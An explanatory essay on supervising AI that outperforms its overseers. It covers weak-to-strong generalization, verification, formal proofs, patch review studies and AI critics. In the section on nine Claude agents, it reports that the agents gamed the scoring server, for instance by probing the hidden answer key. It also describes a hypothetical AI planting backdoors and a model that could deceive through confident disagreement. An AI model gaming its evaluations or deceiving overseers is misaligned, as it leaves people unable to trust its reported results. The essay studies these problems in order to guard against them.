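Suppose two reviewers each label 1,000 patches, of which 500 are sound, 300 have obvious bugs and 200 charge customers twice. One reviewer carelessly mislabels a random 20% of each kind. The other labels all the sound patches and obvious bugs correctly but approves every patch that charges customers twice. Both reviewers label 80% of the patches correctly.

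Now suppose a student sorts the patches into groups according to what it sees in the code, and then learns the most common label in each group. Its accuracy depends on how it groups them:

| Labels from | Share of labels that are right | Student with three groups (sound, obvious bug, double charge) | Student with two groups (sound, faulty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careless reviewer | 80% | 100% | 100% |
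| The reviewer with a blind spot | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The student doesn't learn the careless reviewer's errors, because right labels outnumber wrong ones four to one in every group. Goldberg's models of psychologists beat the psychologists for much the same reason. The student does learn the other reviewer's errors if it treats double charges as a separate group, since every label in that group is wrong. The PGR is then 1 with the careless reviewer and 0 with the other, even though their labels are equally accurate.

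But if the student treats double charges as just more faulty code, it learns to reject them too, because the 300 rejections outnumber the 200 approvals. It then catches a bug its supervisor missed, even though every training label for that bug was wrong.

This correction depends on the mix of patches. Suppose RLHF has made obvious bugs rarer, and the next 1,000 patches include 800 sound ones, 50 with obvious bugs and 150 with double charges. The reviewer now approves more of the faulty patches than she rejects, so the student with two groups approves everything. It is right 80% of the time, compared with 85% for the reviewer. Her blind spot is the same as before, but on the earlier mix the student was more accurate than she was.

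Burns and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on science questions, although real networks don't work by voting within fixed groups. They built a simple student that could reproduce its supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. When the labels were equally accurate but their errors were random, the student became much more accurate than the labels. They then took a supervisor whose mistakes the student could reproduce and flipped some of its labels at random. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, so it had corrected the random errors but still reproduced the supervisor's own mistakes.

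A more extreme test added the supervisor's verdict to the text of every question, so that the student could copy it without working out the answer. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

The reviewer's blind spot looks dangerously easy to copy, because a model that has read many code reviews could learn that she approves tidy patches that pass the tests.

Developers could avoid teaching the student the wrong rule by training it only on patches the reviewer can judge. The student would then have to extend what it learned from easy cases to hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested this with correct labels. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well on the rest. On chess, training on easy puzzles raised the average score, but on the hardest puzzles the models did about as well as they had with no training, or slightly worse.

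### Correcting a label that doesn't fit

The student with two groups corrected its labels because it saw a similarity that the reviewer missed. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove that ordinary training can do something similar in a simple network. They illustrate the idea with pictures of dogs, in which the face is easy to recognize and the tail is hard. It works like this:

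1. The weak supervisor can recognize only faces. If a picture shows only a tail, it guesses.
2. Many pictures show both, and the supervisor labels most of these correctly because of the face.
3. The student can learn to recognize both. From these pictures, it learns that tails also go with the label "dog".
4. When a picture shows only a tail, the student follows what it has learned, even if the supervisor guessed wrong.

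The student picks up the common patterns before it memorizes the exceptions, so it can be almost perfectly accurate while still disagreeing with many of its labels. When Oh and colleagues kept training until the student fitted every label, its error rate rose back close to the supervisor's.

Burns and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in large language models. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often peaked and began to drop before it had finished one pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the ChatGPT preferences and 15 on the language tasks, but they could find the peak only by checking the student against correct answers.

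In the payment patches, a comment saying that retries can charge twice might correspond to the face, and the missing check would correspond to the tail. If the reviewer rejects patches that contain the comment, the student could learn that the missing check is bad. But the analogy fails at the guessing step. Oh and colleagues' supervisor is wrong half the time when it sees only a tail, so its errors roughly cancel. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong approves the patch, so her errors all push the student in the same direction.

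### What the student inherits

Another line of theory ties the student's gain to how badly it fits its labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, restate an identity that Charikar and colleagues published in 2024. Suppose the labels are numerical scores, the student can represent only certain patterns, and the true scores follow one of them. If training finds the pattern closest to the supervisor's scores, then

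supervisor's error = student's error + misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's scores and the supervisor's. The error of each is the average squared difference between its scores and the true scores. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 3, the student's error is 2. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent is at right angles to everything the student can represent, so training leaves it out. A student that could match the supervisor perfectly would have a misfit of zero, and its error would equal the supervisor's.

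*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the result to other measures of error. Under certain assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. But a student that has misunderstood the task also disagrees with its supervisor, so disagreement alone isn't evidence of improvement.

The most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the weak supervisors have the same average error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The cases differ in whether the student can represent the largest errors. In the example with three groups of patches, a careless reviewer who is right 80% of the time produces a perfect student, while one who is right 90% of the time but always misses the same bug produces a student that is right 90% of the time.

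Developers can't generally tell from the labels alone which supervisor is better. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which two supervisors give identical labels and produce identical students. The best policy gives the supervisors weights of 5/8 and 3/8 in one world, and the reverse in the other. Developers couldn't tell which world they were in, even with unlimited unlabeled examples.

Some examples with known answers would help tell apart the supervisors still in question. The number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how similar they are, not on how complex the student is. These proofs apply when only a simple final layer of the student learns from the labels, so they don't cover the usual practice of adjusting a whole language model.

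Training on more of a weak teacher's labels can make the student worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a student no more powerful than its teacher. In some conditions, the student beats the teacher only with an intermediate number of labels. With too few, it learns too little about the task, and with too many, it can reconstruct the teacher completely, including its mistakes. The paper cites a large study of language models that found a similar decline in student performance as the number of teacher-labeled examples grew.

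This is consistent with the rule that random errors average out, because that rule covers errors like those of a careless person, who may well get the same patch right on a second try. A small model that always gives its best guess repeats its mistake, so collecting more of its labels gives a more precise picture of that mistake.

A student can outperform its supervisor without ever reaching the right answer. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) ask in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* whether weak supervision can give a consistent estimator, meaning one that converges to the right answer as the data grows. In their framework, a model has learned many hidden "concepts", such as different ways of answering a question, and alignment should change how often it uses each one. Training directly on the weak labels doesn't give a consistent estimator, because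 the supervisor's bias remains however many labels there are.

Their framework leads to the same conclusion about label refinement, in which the strong model sees some weakly labeled examples and writes new labels. The examples help it infer the right concept, but it sometimes confuses one concept with another, and that confusion gets into the new labels. Somerstep and colleagues show that an idealized procedure can undo the confusion in theory, but they say it may not be practical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

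### Learning when to distrust the labels

If wrong labels limit what the student learns, developers can train it to disagree with some of them. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But the method sometimes reduced performance when the two models were of similar size, and it can't help if the student is confidently wrong.

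Other methods are more selective about which labels the strong model learns from. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) train a classifier to recognize questions that the strong model can answer by itself, and use the model's own answers for those. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) combines several weak supervisors and adjusts their weights during training. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes retraining the strong model on the examples it is most confident about, to address biases that the supervisor and the data share, such as labels skewed toward certain groups of patients.

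Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead train a small network on questions with known answers to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether its answer is right. The network then scores the supervisor's labels on a different set of questions, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

In their chess experiments, the supervisor, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, solved 6.9% of the test puzzles. A student with 14 billion parameters solved 38.1% after training on randomly chosen labels from this supervisor, 39.9% after training on the official solutions and 44.1% after training on the trusted labels. When each student taught the next larger one, the last solved 48.2%.

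Trusted labels probably beat the official solutions mainly because of which puzzles the method selected, since about 95% of the trusted labels matched the official solution. Some of the labels that differed were stronger moves than the official ones, according to a chess engine. In a different family of models, however, the largest student solved only 41.5% of puzzles with trusted labels, compared with 54.5% with official solutions.

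On general-knowledge questions, the same supervisor scored 52.6%. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 87.1% after training on trusted labels and 87.0% after training on correct answers, which would be a PGR of about 1. But the student already scored 79.4% before any training, which would be a PGR of 0.78. A high PGR can therefore mean mainly that the student was good to begin with and the weak labels did not make it worse. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring progress from the student's own starting point. By that measure, randomly chosen labels recovered 87% of the possible gain.

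The method works less well when the new task has a different form, for instance when the network learns to assess trustworthiness on multiple-choice questions and then has to judge chess moves. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. Nobody can read a human reviewer's internal activity the way they read a small model's, so the nearest substitute is her stated confidence. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, so filtering by confidence would have removed few of their errors.

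### Nine Claude agents and a hidden answer key

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an attempt by Wen, Qiu and colleagues to automate the search for better methods. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat answers was better.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, drawing out the student's own judgments without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best of them reached a PGR of 0.23.

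Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data, and they shared code and findings. They chose their own experiments and sent the student's predictions to a server, which compared them with the true answers and returned the PGR. After five days, 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000, they reached a PGR of 0.97. When the agents weren't given different starting directions, they soon converged on similar ideas, but they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

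One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, learns when the weak label is likely to be wrong:

1. Before any training, the strong model compares the two answers several times, with different instructions and with the answers in both orders. This gives its opinion and shows how stable that opinion is.
2. For each pair, the method records how confident the supervisor is, how strong and stable the student's opinion is, and whether they agree.
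3. It estimates the supervisor's hit rate and false-positive rate separately for different kinds of pairs. It has no true answers, so it looks for the rates that best explain the supervisor's labels, given the strong model's opinions.
4. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the weak label with the strong model's opinion, and trains the student on the resulting probabilities.
5. It repeats the estimate with the trained student's opinions, which should be better than the original ones, and trains again.

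Suppose the strong model thinks there is a 70% chance that answer A is better, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor picks the better answer 90% of the time on pairs like this one, the chance that A is better falls to (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), or 21%. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, it falls only to (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or 61%, so the strong model trains on a label that still leans toward A.

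The method depends on the estimated error rates. When the reviewer approves a patch and the model suspects a double charge, their disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong, so the method has to assume that the strong model's opinions are a reasonable guide. Li and Cai say that avoiding this kind of assumption requires some known answers.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports whether two of the best methods also worked on math and code when the researchers adjusted only their settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still twice what the researchers' tuned methods achieved on code. The second method, which relied on the strong model's judgments from before training, had a PGR of 0.75 on math but made the model worse on code, where those judgments were much less accurate.

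Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the gain was 0.5 points, within the range of noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as a lower-scoring one, with a PGR of 0.78, that estimates the supervisor's errors. The result therefore shows little about how the highest-scoring method would do in production. The researchers suspect that they asked for the model's opinion too crudely, as a single choice of A or B, and that letting it reason first might work better.

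The 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would do on new chat data, because the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and keep whatever scored best. The 0.94 on math is better evidence for the method, since the agents hadn't developed it on that task. The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers hadn't foreseen. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, or changed one prediction at a time and used the change in PGR to work out the true answer. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

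A more basic limitation is that the server needed the true answers to calculate PGR, and nobody has those answers when people supervise a model whose work they can't judge. A developer without them could easily have adopted the second method for code and not noticed that it made the student worse. Anthropic hopes to use tasks with known answers to find methods that also work on tasks without them. The math results offer some support for this, but the code and production results show that success on one task isn't enough to rely on.

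### From small models to human raters

Burns and colleagues warned of two ways in which their experiments could be too optimistic about human supervisors. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, because they learn from human writing. The students in 2023 had no comparable practice at predicting small models' mistakes. Encouragingly, larger students were less likely to repeat their supervisors' errors, but this trend could reverse with human errors if larger models are better at predicting them. Little of the gain might then remain, as in the test where the student could read the supervisor's verdict.

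Their other concern is that the students may have seen good human judgments during their earlier training, because people had already written about many of the tasks online. Knowledge that no one has written down could be harder to bring out. To address this, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label photographs for two newer models that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The stronger student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42. The other student's PGR was 0.58.

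A student model can outperform its supervisor even if it has never seen anyone do the task. A model can distinguish spaniels from buses by their appearance without having learned either word, but good and bad research plans may not form such clear groups.

Some evidence comes from real human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) have a model label the data itself. Their method searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from the other labels. They tested it on guessing which of two blog posts was written by a man. Five people were right about 60% of the time. The model reached 80% with its own labels, the same as with correct labels, and did worse with the people's labels. It evidently had an ability that human supervision failed to bring out. But the people's labels for its examples were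 right only 53.8% of the time, so they contained hardly any information about the task.

The researchers then trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model built this way. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so the comparison can't show whether the assistant avoided errors that the scoring model also misses.

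Without human labels, the model has to find the intended task by itself, and it may settle on a different one. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, their method did no better than chance at finding it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can also happen when the target is truth. Most of the methods tested sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. On math problems, accuracy fell when the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of the solutions. Some methods also did badly when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as they would be for a reviewer looking for rare malicious code. Combining methods helped only partly.

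The experiments with small supervisors may be too pessimistic in other respects. Part of human error is random, and that part averages out more easily than a small model's repeated mistakes. A person can also spend a day on a hard case, run a test or ask a colleague, while the weak supervisors in these studies labeled each example only once.

Most of the studies also omit the step that makes RLHF risky, which is using the student as a reward model and training another model against it. They only measure how often the student judges a fixed set of examples correctly. Burns and colleagues listed this step as future work. A student with a PGR of 0.9 on ordinary patches could therefore still give full marks to patches that cause double charges when used as a reward model, if training finds enough of them.

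Methods that let the student overrule its supervisor also require the student to report its judgment honestly. Burns and colleagues explicitly assume that a model fresh from its initial training may be very capable but has no long-term goals that would lead it to deceive anyone. If that were false, a confident disagreement with the reviewer could be either a correction or an attempt to get a bad patch approved, and a method that rewards confidence would reinforce both.

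## When is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Methods that let a strong model overrule its supervisor depend on the model's own judgment. Another approach leaves the supervisor in charge and relies on the fact that people can often recognize a good answer they couldn't have found themselves. If that holds for the work AI models do, evaluators don't need to be as capable as the models they judge.

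### Factors, a counterexample and a queen sacrifice

Factoring is the clearest case. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines someone who multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and asks others to find them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. A source that is usually wrong would still be useful, because each wrong pair takes so little time to reject.

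Counterexamples can be just as easy to check. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler conjectured that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer search that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone can check this equation with pencil and paper.

A weaker chess player might never think of giving up her queen. If a stronger player shows her that every reply leads to checkmate within three moves, she can go through the replies and see that the sacrifice works. But she can't check a quiet move this way if its benefit appears thirty moves later.

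NP is the set of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. The definition does not require such evidence for a "no". Similarly, one counterexample refuted Euler's conjecture, but no number of failed searches for one could have proved it.

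The payment patch has the same asymmetry. Someone can show that it is faulty with one sequence of events that charges a customer twice, which the reviewer can replay, but showing that it is sound requires an argument that covers every possible sequence.

### Phones, employees and conference papers

Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas besides mathematics. Sports fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Companies judge their employees in far less time than the employees spend working.

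Research is the most relevant example. Leike estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they made the same decision 77% of the time.

Chance could account for much of the 77% agreement. If each committee accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would agree on 62.5% of all the papers, so the observed agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.39. Agreement also doesn't show accuracy, and the *BMJ* reviewers missed about 70% of the planted errors.

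Beren (2024) makes a similar argument about machines in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, giving as one reason that reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the models they judge. But this shows only that people's ratings can be predicted with little compute, and true quality may still be hard to judge. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality fell faster under optimization when the reward model was smaller.

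Leike also gives exceptions. Most buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell whether a pill contains what the label promises, because that takes a laboratory, so the market is full of poor products. It is also easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a scribble is yours. An audience member at a talk where Leike used this example pointed out that the reverse is true of digital signatures, because only the holder of a secret key can produce one but everyone can verify it. How hard something is to check therefore depends partly on the form in which people ask for it.

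### One flaw in a long piece of work

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, takes the opposing side in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that close research into almost any household object would reveal faults that the owner would have been better off paying to avoid. A badly placed screen, for example, makes people hold their necks at an awkward angle, which they notice only when their necks hurt hours later. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice when they choose. Similarly, training does little to correct faults in a model that its evaluators don't notice.

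Wentworth presents this as a disagreement with Paul Christiano and attributes to him the view that checking is generally easy. Some commenters replied that Christiano doesn't hold this view and that delegation doesn't require checking to be generally easy. For example, a buyer may overlook a fridge's faults but still be better off than if she had tried to build one. Wentworth answers that delegation can be unsafe if survival depends on even one property that people can't verify.

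The two sides are partly answering different questions. Whether it makes sense to delegate depends on how hard checking is compared with doing the work yourself, while the safety of the result depends on how good the checking is. Good checking matters most when one flaw can spoil the whole result.

Suppose a codebase has 200 parts, each with a 1% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that all of them are sound is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. A reviewer who finds and fixes 80% of the flaws raises that chance to 67%. To reach 95%, she would have to find and fix more than 97% of them. This calculation assumes that flaws are independent and that each is confined to one part, so it leaves out bugs like the double charge, which come from how the parts interact.

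Deliberately hidden flaws are even harder to find. Leike gives the example of a malicious AI that plants a backdoor in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will see nothing wrong with the code. If she also can't run the code safely, Leike thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

### What the evaluator still has to judge

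Machines can do much of the checking. A test runs the program on particular inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Fatigue and tidy comments don't affect the outcome, but the test covers only the inputs it tries. If a bug appears on one input in 10,000, then 1,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing it.

A formal proof can cover every input. The author writes it in a language such as Lean, and a program checks whether each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that this suits AI models well, because it doesn't matter if they invent nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

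Until recently, writing Lean proofs was "excruciatingly tedious", according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026). But when OpenAI settled a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, it published a Lean proof at the same time as the readable one. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains why mathematicians value Lean proofs. Nobody can personally verify every result they build on, so mathematicians tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust.

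With a proof checker, the evaluator doesn't have to judge the steps of a proof, but she still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim she wanted proved. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, this meant reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages for OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

An expert may be able to handle twelve precise statements about mathematics, but ordinary software is often harder to specify. Suppose the payment company asks for a proof that its code never charges a customer twice for one order. A patch that never charges anyone meets this requirement, so the company adds that every completed order must have a charge. A patch that treats two identical purchases as one order could still pass, depending on how the statement defines an order.

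The proof would also have to assume something about the payment provider, perhaps that its records are always up to date. If the records lag by a second, customers may pay twice even though the proof is valid. The reviewer can't find this error by checking the proof again. She has to know how the provider works, and if she had known that, she might have spotted the original bug.

### A machine-checked refutation

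The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a claim about how much harder it is to find an answer than to check one. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and at least one of those switches must be in its named position. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the list, but there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible settings. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant c above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> time.

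OpenAI's AI refuted this in October 2026. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the new algorithm's running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>

The O hides a constant, but the exponent still falls below cn for every fixed c above zero once n is large enough, which refutes the hypothesis.

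*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. The weaker bound is still enough to refute ETH, but the sharper one rests on the ordinary written proof. Someone also had to check that the formal statement expressed the intended result. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that it does for the weaker bound.

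The proof doesn't make the algorithm useful. Szeider calculated that even the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will beat the method that practical solvers use. A developer who rewarded a model for a provably faster 3-SAT algorithm in the hope of improving scheduling software would have received a correct proof that didn't improve the software.

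A proof can also be valid without being understandable to people. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo found the first version OpenAI sent completely unreadable, so the outside experts helped prepare a clearer one before publication. They plan to write a fully human-readable proof. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes similar trouble with an AI's solution to one of their own open problems. The solution was well written on the surface, but the AI had pushed through complications that would have made most mathematicians look for a simpler approach.

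Human proofs can also be checked without being understood. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student checking every step of a difficult proof. His adviser then asked for the intuition behind it, and Fortnow "had nothing". A proof checker leaves its user in the same position. That is fine if she only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but not if she has to decide what to work on next.

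### What a proof about software covers

A proof about software also establishes only what its statement covers. Suppose a model proves that single-threaded programs (ones that do one thing at a time) built from a certain library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary testing couldn't establish that, because there are far too many inputs to try.

The statement doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once. It also doesn't establish that the library's results are correct, since a program can calculate the wrong answer without misusing memory. A company that used the library could stop worrying about one well-defined kind of failure and give its reviewers more time for other kinds.

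### Code that passes its tests

Most AI-written code comes with tests at best, and passing them is a poor guide to whether the code is acceptable. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three open-source projects, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

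The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

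Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so the result doesn't mean that half of the patches were wrong. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of these style problems. The models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

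METR's *Research Update* (2025) had found much the same on 18 tasks from two large projects. The AI's code often worked but wasn't usable as it stood, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low general quality. Those tasks were much bigger than the ones in the later study, with human solutions that changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so a different but equally good solution may fail. This seems to have been rare in the patches METR studied. When maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues, they found valid patches for only one.

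Training a model only on test results doesn't reward it for writing code that people can maintain, although reviewers can easily see whether it does. In the double-charge example, the reviewer misses the bug, but one well-chosen test would catch it. Developers who replace reviewers with tests can therefore learn about bugs that reviewers miss, but they lose information about whether the code is maintainable.

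### How exact a check has to be

Even if checking is easier than producing, an evaluator may not check well enough to be useful. Suppose a model writes answers until the evaluator accepts one. The chance that the accepted answer is correct is

c × hit rate / (c × hit rate + (1 − c) × false-positive rate)

where c is the share of the model's answers that are correct. The improvement over c is one way to measure the generation–verification gap, meaning how much better a model does when something selects among its answers.

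| Evaluator | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Accepted answer is correct, if 50% of all answers are | Accepted answer is correct, if 1% of all answers are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Very good check | 95% | 1% | 99% | 49% |
| Good check | 95% | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Programmers judging assertions | 74% | 51% | 59% | 1.4% |

The last row uses the rates that Kaufman and Murali measured. Evaluators with those rates would improve a model slightly on easy tasks and hardly at all on hard ones. Correct answers are rarer on harder tasks, so the check has to be more exact. In factoring, the answers can come from an unreliable source because multiplying the proposed factors exposes any wrong pair.

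METR's study measured the same quantity. After the adjustment, a patch that passed the tests had roughly an even chance of satisfying a maintainer.

Training can change how easy a model's answers are to check. Leike describes an experiment in which people had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a grade-school math problem was right. When researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became worse at judging its solutions. The researchers also tried rewarding the model for convincing a small AI verifier, which was learning to tell its solutions from deliberately wrong ones. People then judged the solutions faster and more accurately, but the model solved far fewer problems than it could have. Leike suggests letting the model think privately before writing a readable solution, which the researchers hadn't tried.

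### Work whose results come late

Most tasks with good machine checks are of the kind Shanteau found experts do well, in which the problem splits into parts and feedback is quick. Yang and colleagues list creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated interactions with other systems among the tasks that lack an exact check. Such tasks may have several good outcomes, and which is best can depend on taste or on what happens much later.

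Waiting to see what happens is usually too slow for training. The Python experiment by Rad and colleagues ran for 1,410 steps, and each step needed results for what the model had just written. If the results took a minute at each step, the total wait would be about a day. If they took six months, as customers' complaints about double charges might, it would be 705 years.

Research can take even longer to judge. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* lists supersonic airliners, zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil among the ideas that looked good until people had built and sold them, sometimes for decades. Until then, evaluators would have given high ratings to a model trained to propose such ideas.

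Sometimes waiting for the outcome is unsafe. Leike gives the example of checking whether an AI agent's actions would harm someone, where running the actions to find out would defeat the purpose. Developers can use a simulation instead, as the payment company could by testing each patch on a simulated network. But the simulation will reveal the double charge only if somebody thinks to make it sometimes drop the connection between the charge and its confirmation.

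## How far can AI critics and AI judges extend what people can perceive?

If the reviewer doesn't think of testing a dropped connection, an AI model might suggest it. Developers use AI models to help evaluators in three main ways, and each leaves the person with a different job:

| Form of help | Limit it addresses | What the person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A critic lists possible flaws in an output | The evaluator has little time, or never thought to look for that kind of flaw | Whether each alleged flaw is real |
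| Two models debate, and each attacks the other's case | The evaluator knows less than the models and would otherwise hear only one side | Which argument is right when both sound convincing |
| An AI judge gives the verdict | There are too few people to read everything | Whether the AI judge is accurate, including on work that nobody has checked |

### Critics that point to possible flaws

OpenAI tested AI critics on summaries in a 2022 study by William Saunders and colleagues, and on code in 2024 with a model called CriticGPT. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in this early work, critiques helped people find flaws, but critics sometimes invented problems. It also reports that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticize.

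Checking invented flaws takes the evaluator time. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of faulty patches and 30% of sound ones. If 20 of 100 patches are faulty, it objects to 16 faulty patches and 24 sound ones, so most of its objections are wrong. The critic is still very useful if the reviewer can check each objection in a minute, because she catches 16 faulty patches in 40 minutes, while she caught 5 on her own. If she can't check the objections, she has to either reject 24 sound patches or ignore the critic.

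A good critique of the payment patch would give the reviewer a sequence of events that charges a customer twice. Once she replayed it, she would easily see a difference between the two patches that she couldn't perceive at all before.

Elasky and colleagues tested critics on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where a program could establish the right answer. One model wrote an answer and defended it, and a second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker AI model then judged whether the answer was correct. In three of the five pairs of models tested, adding the critic reduced the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected hardly any more correct answers. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a single critique did about as well as a longer exchange.

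In the other two pairs, the critic didn't help. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answer far less often when it had a critic's opinion to read. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at evaluating the answer and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. They can't separate the effects of these two conditions, because they had only five pairs and both conditions failed together.

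### When people follow wrong advice

People also check less when they can see an AI's opinion. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, which included tasks such as spotting deceptive answers, unsafe plans by AI agents and factual errors. At least three people answered each question, and the most common answer was taken as the group's answer.

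Some people had no help. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. In a third setup, Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Parts filled in by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions, without and with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
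| Accuracy where the AI alone was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change in accuracy where the AI alone was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

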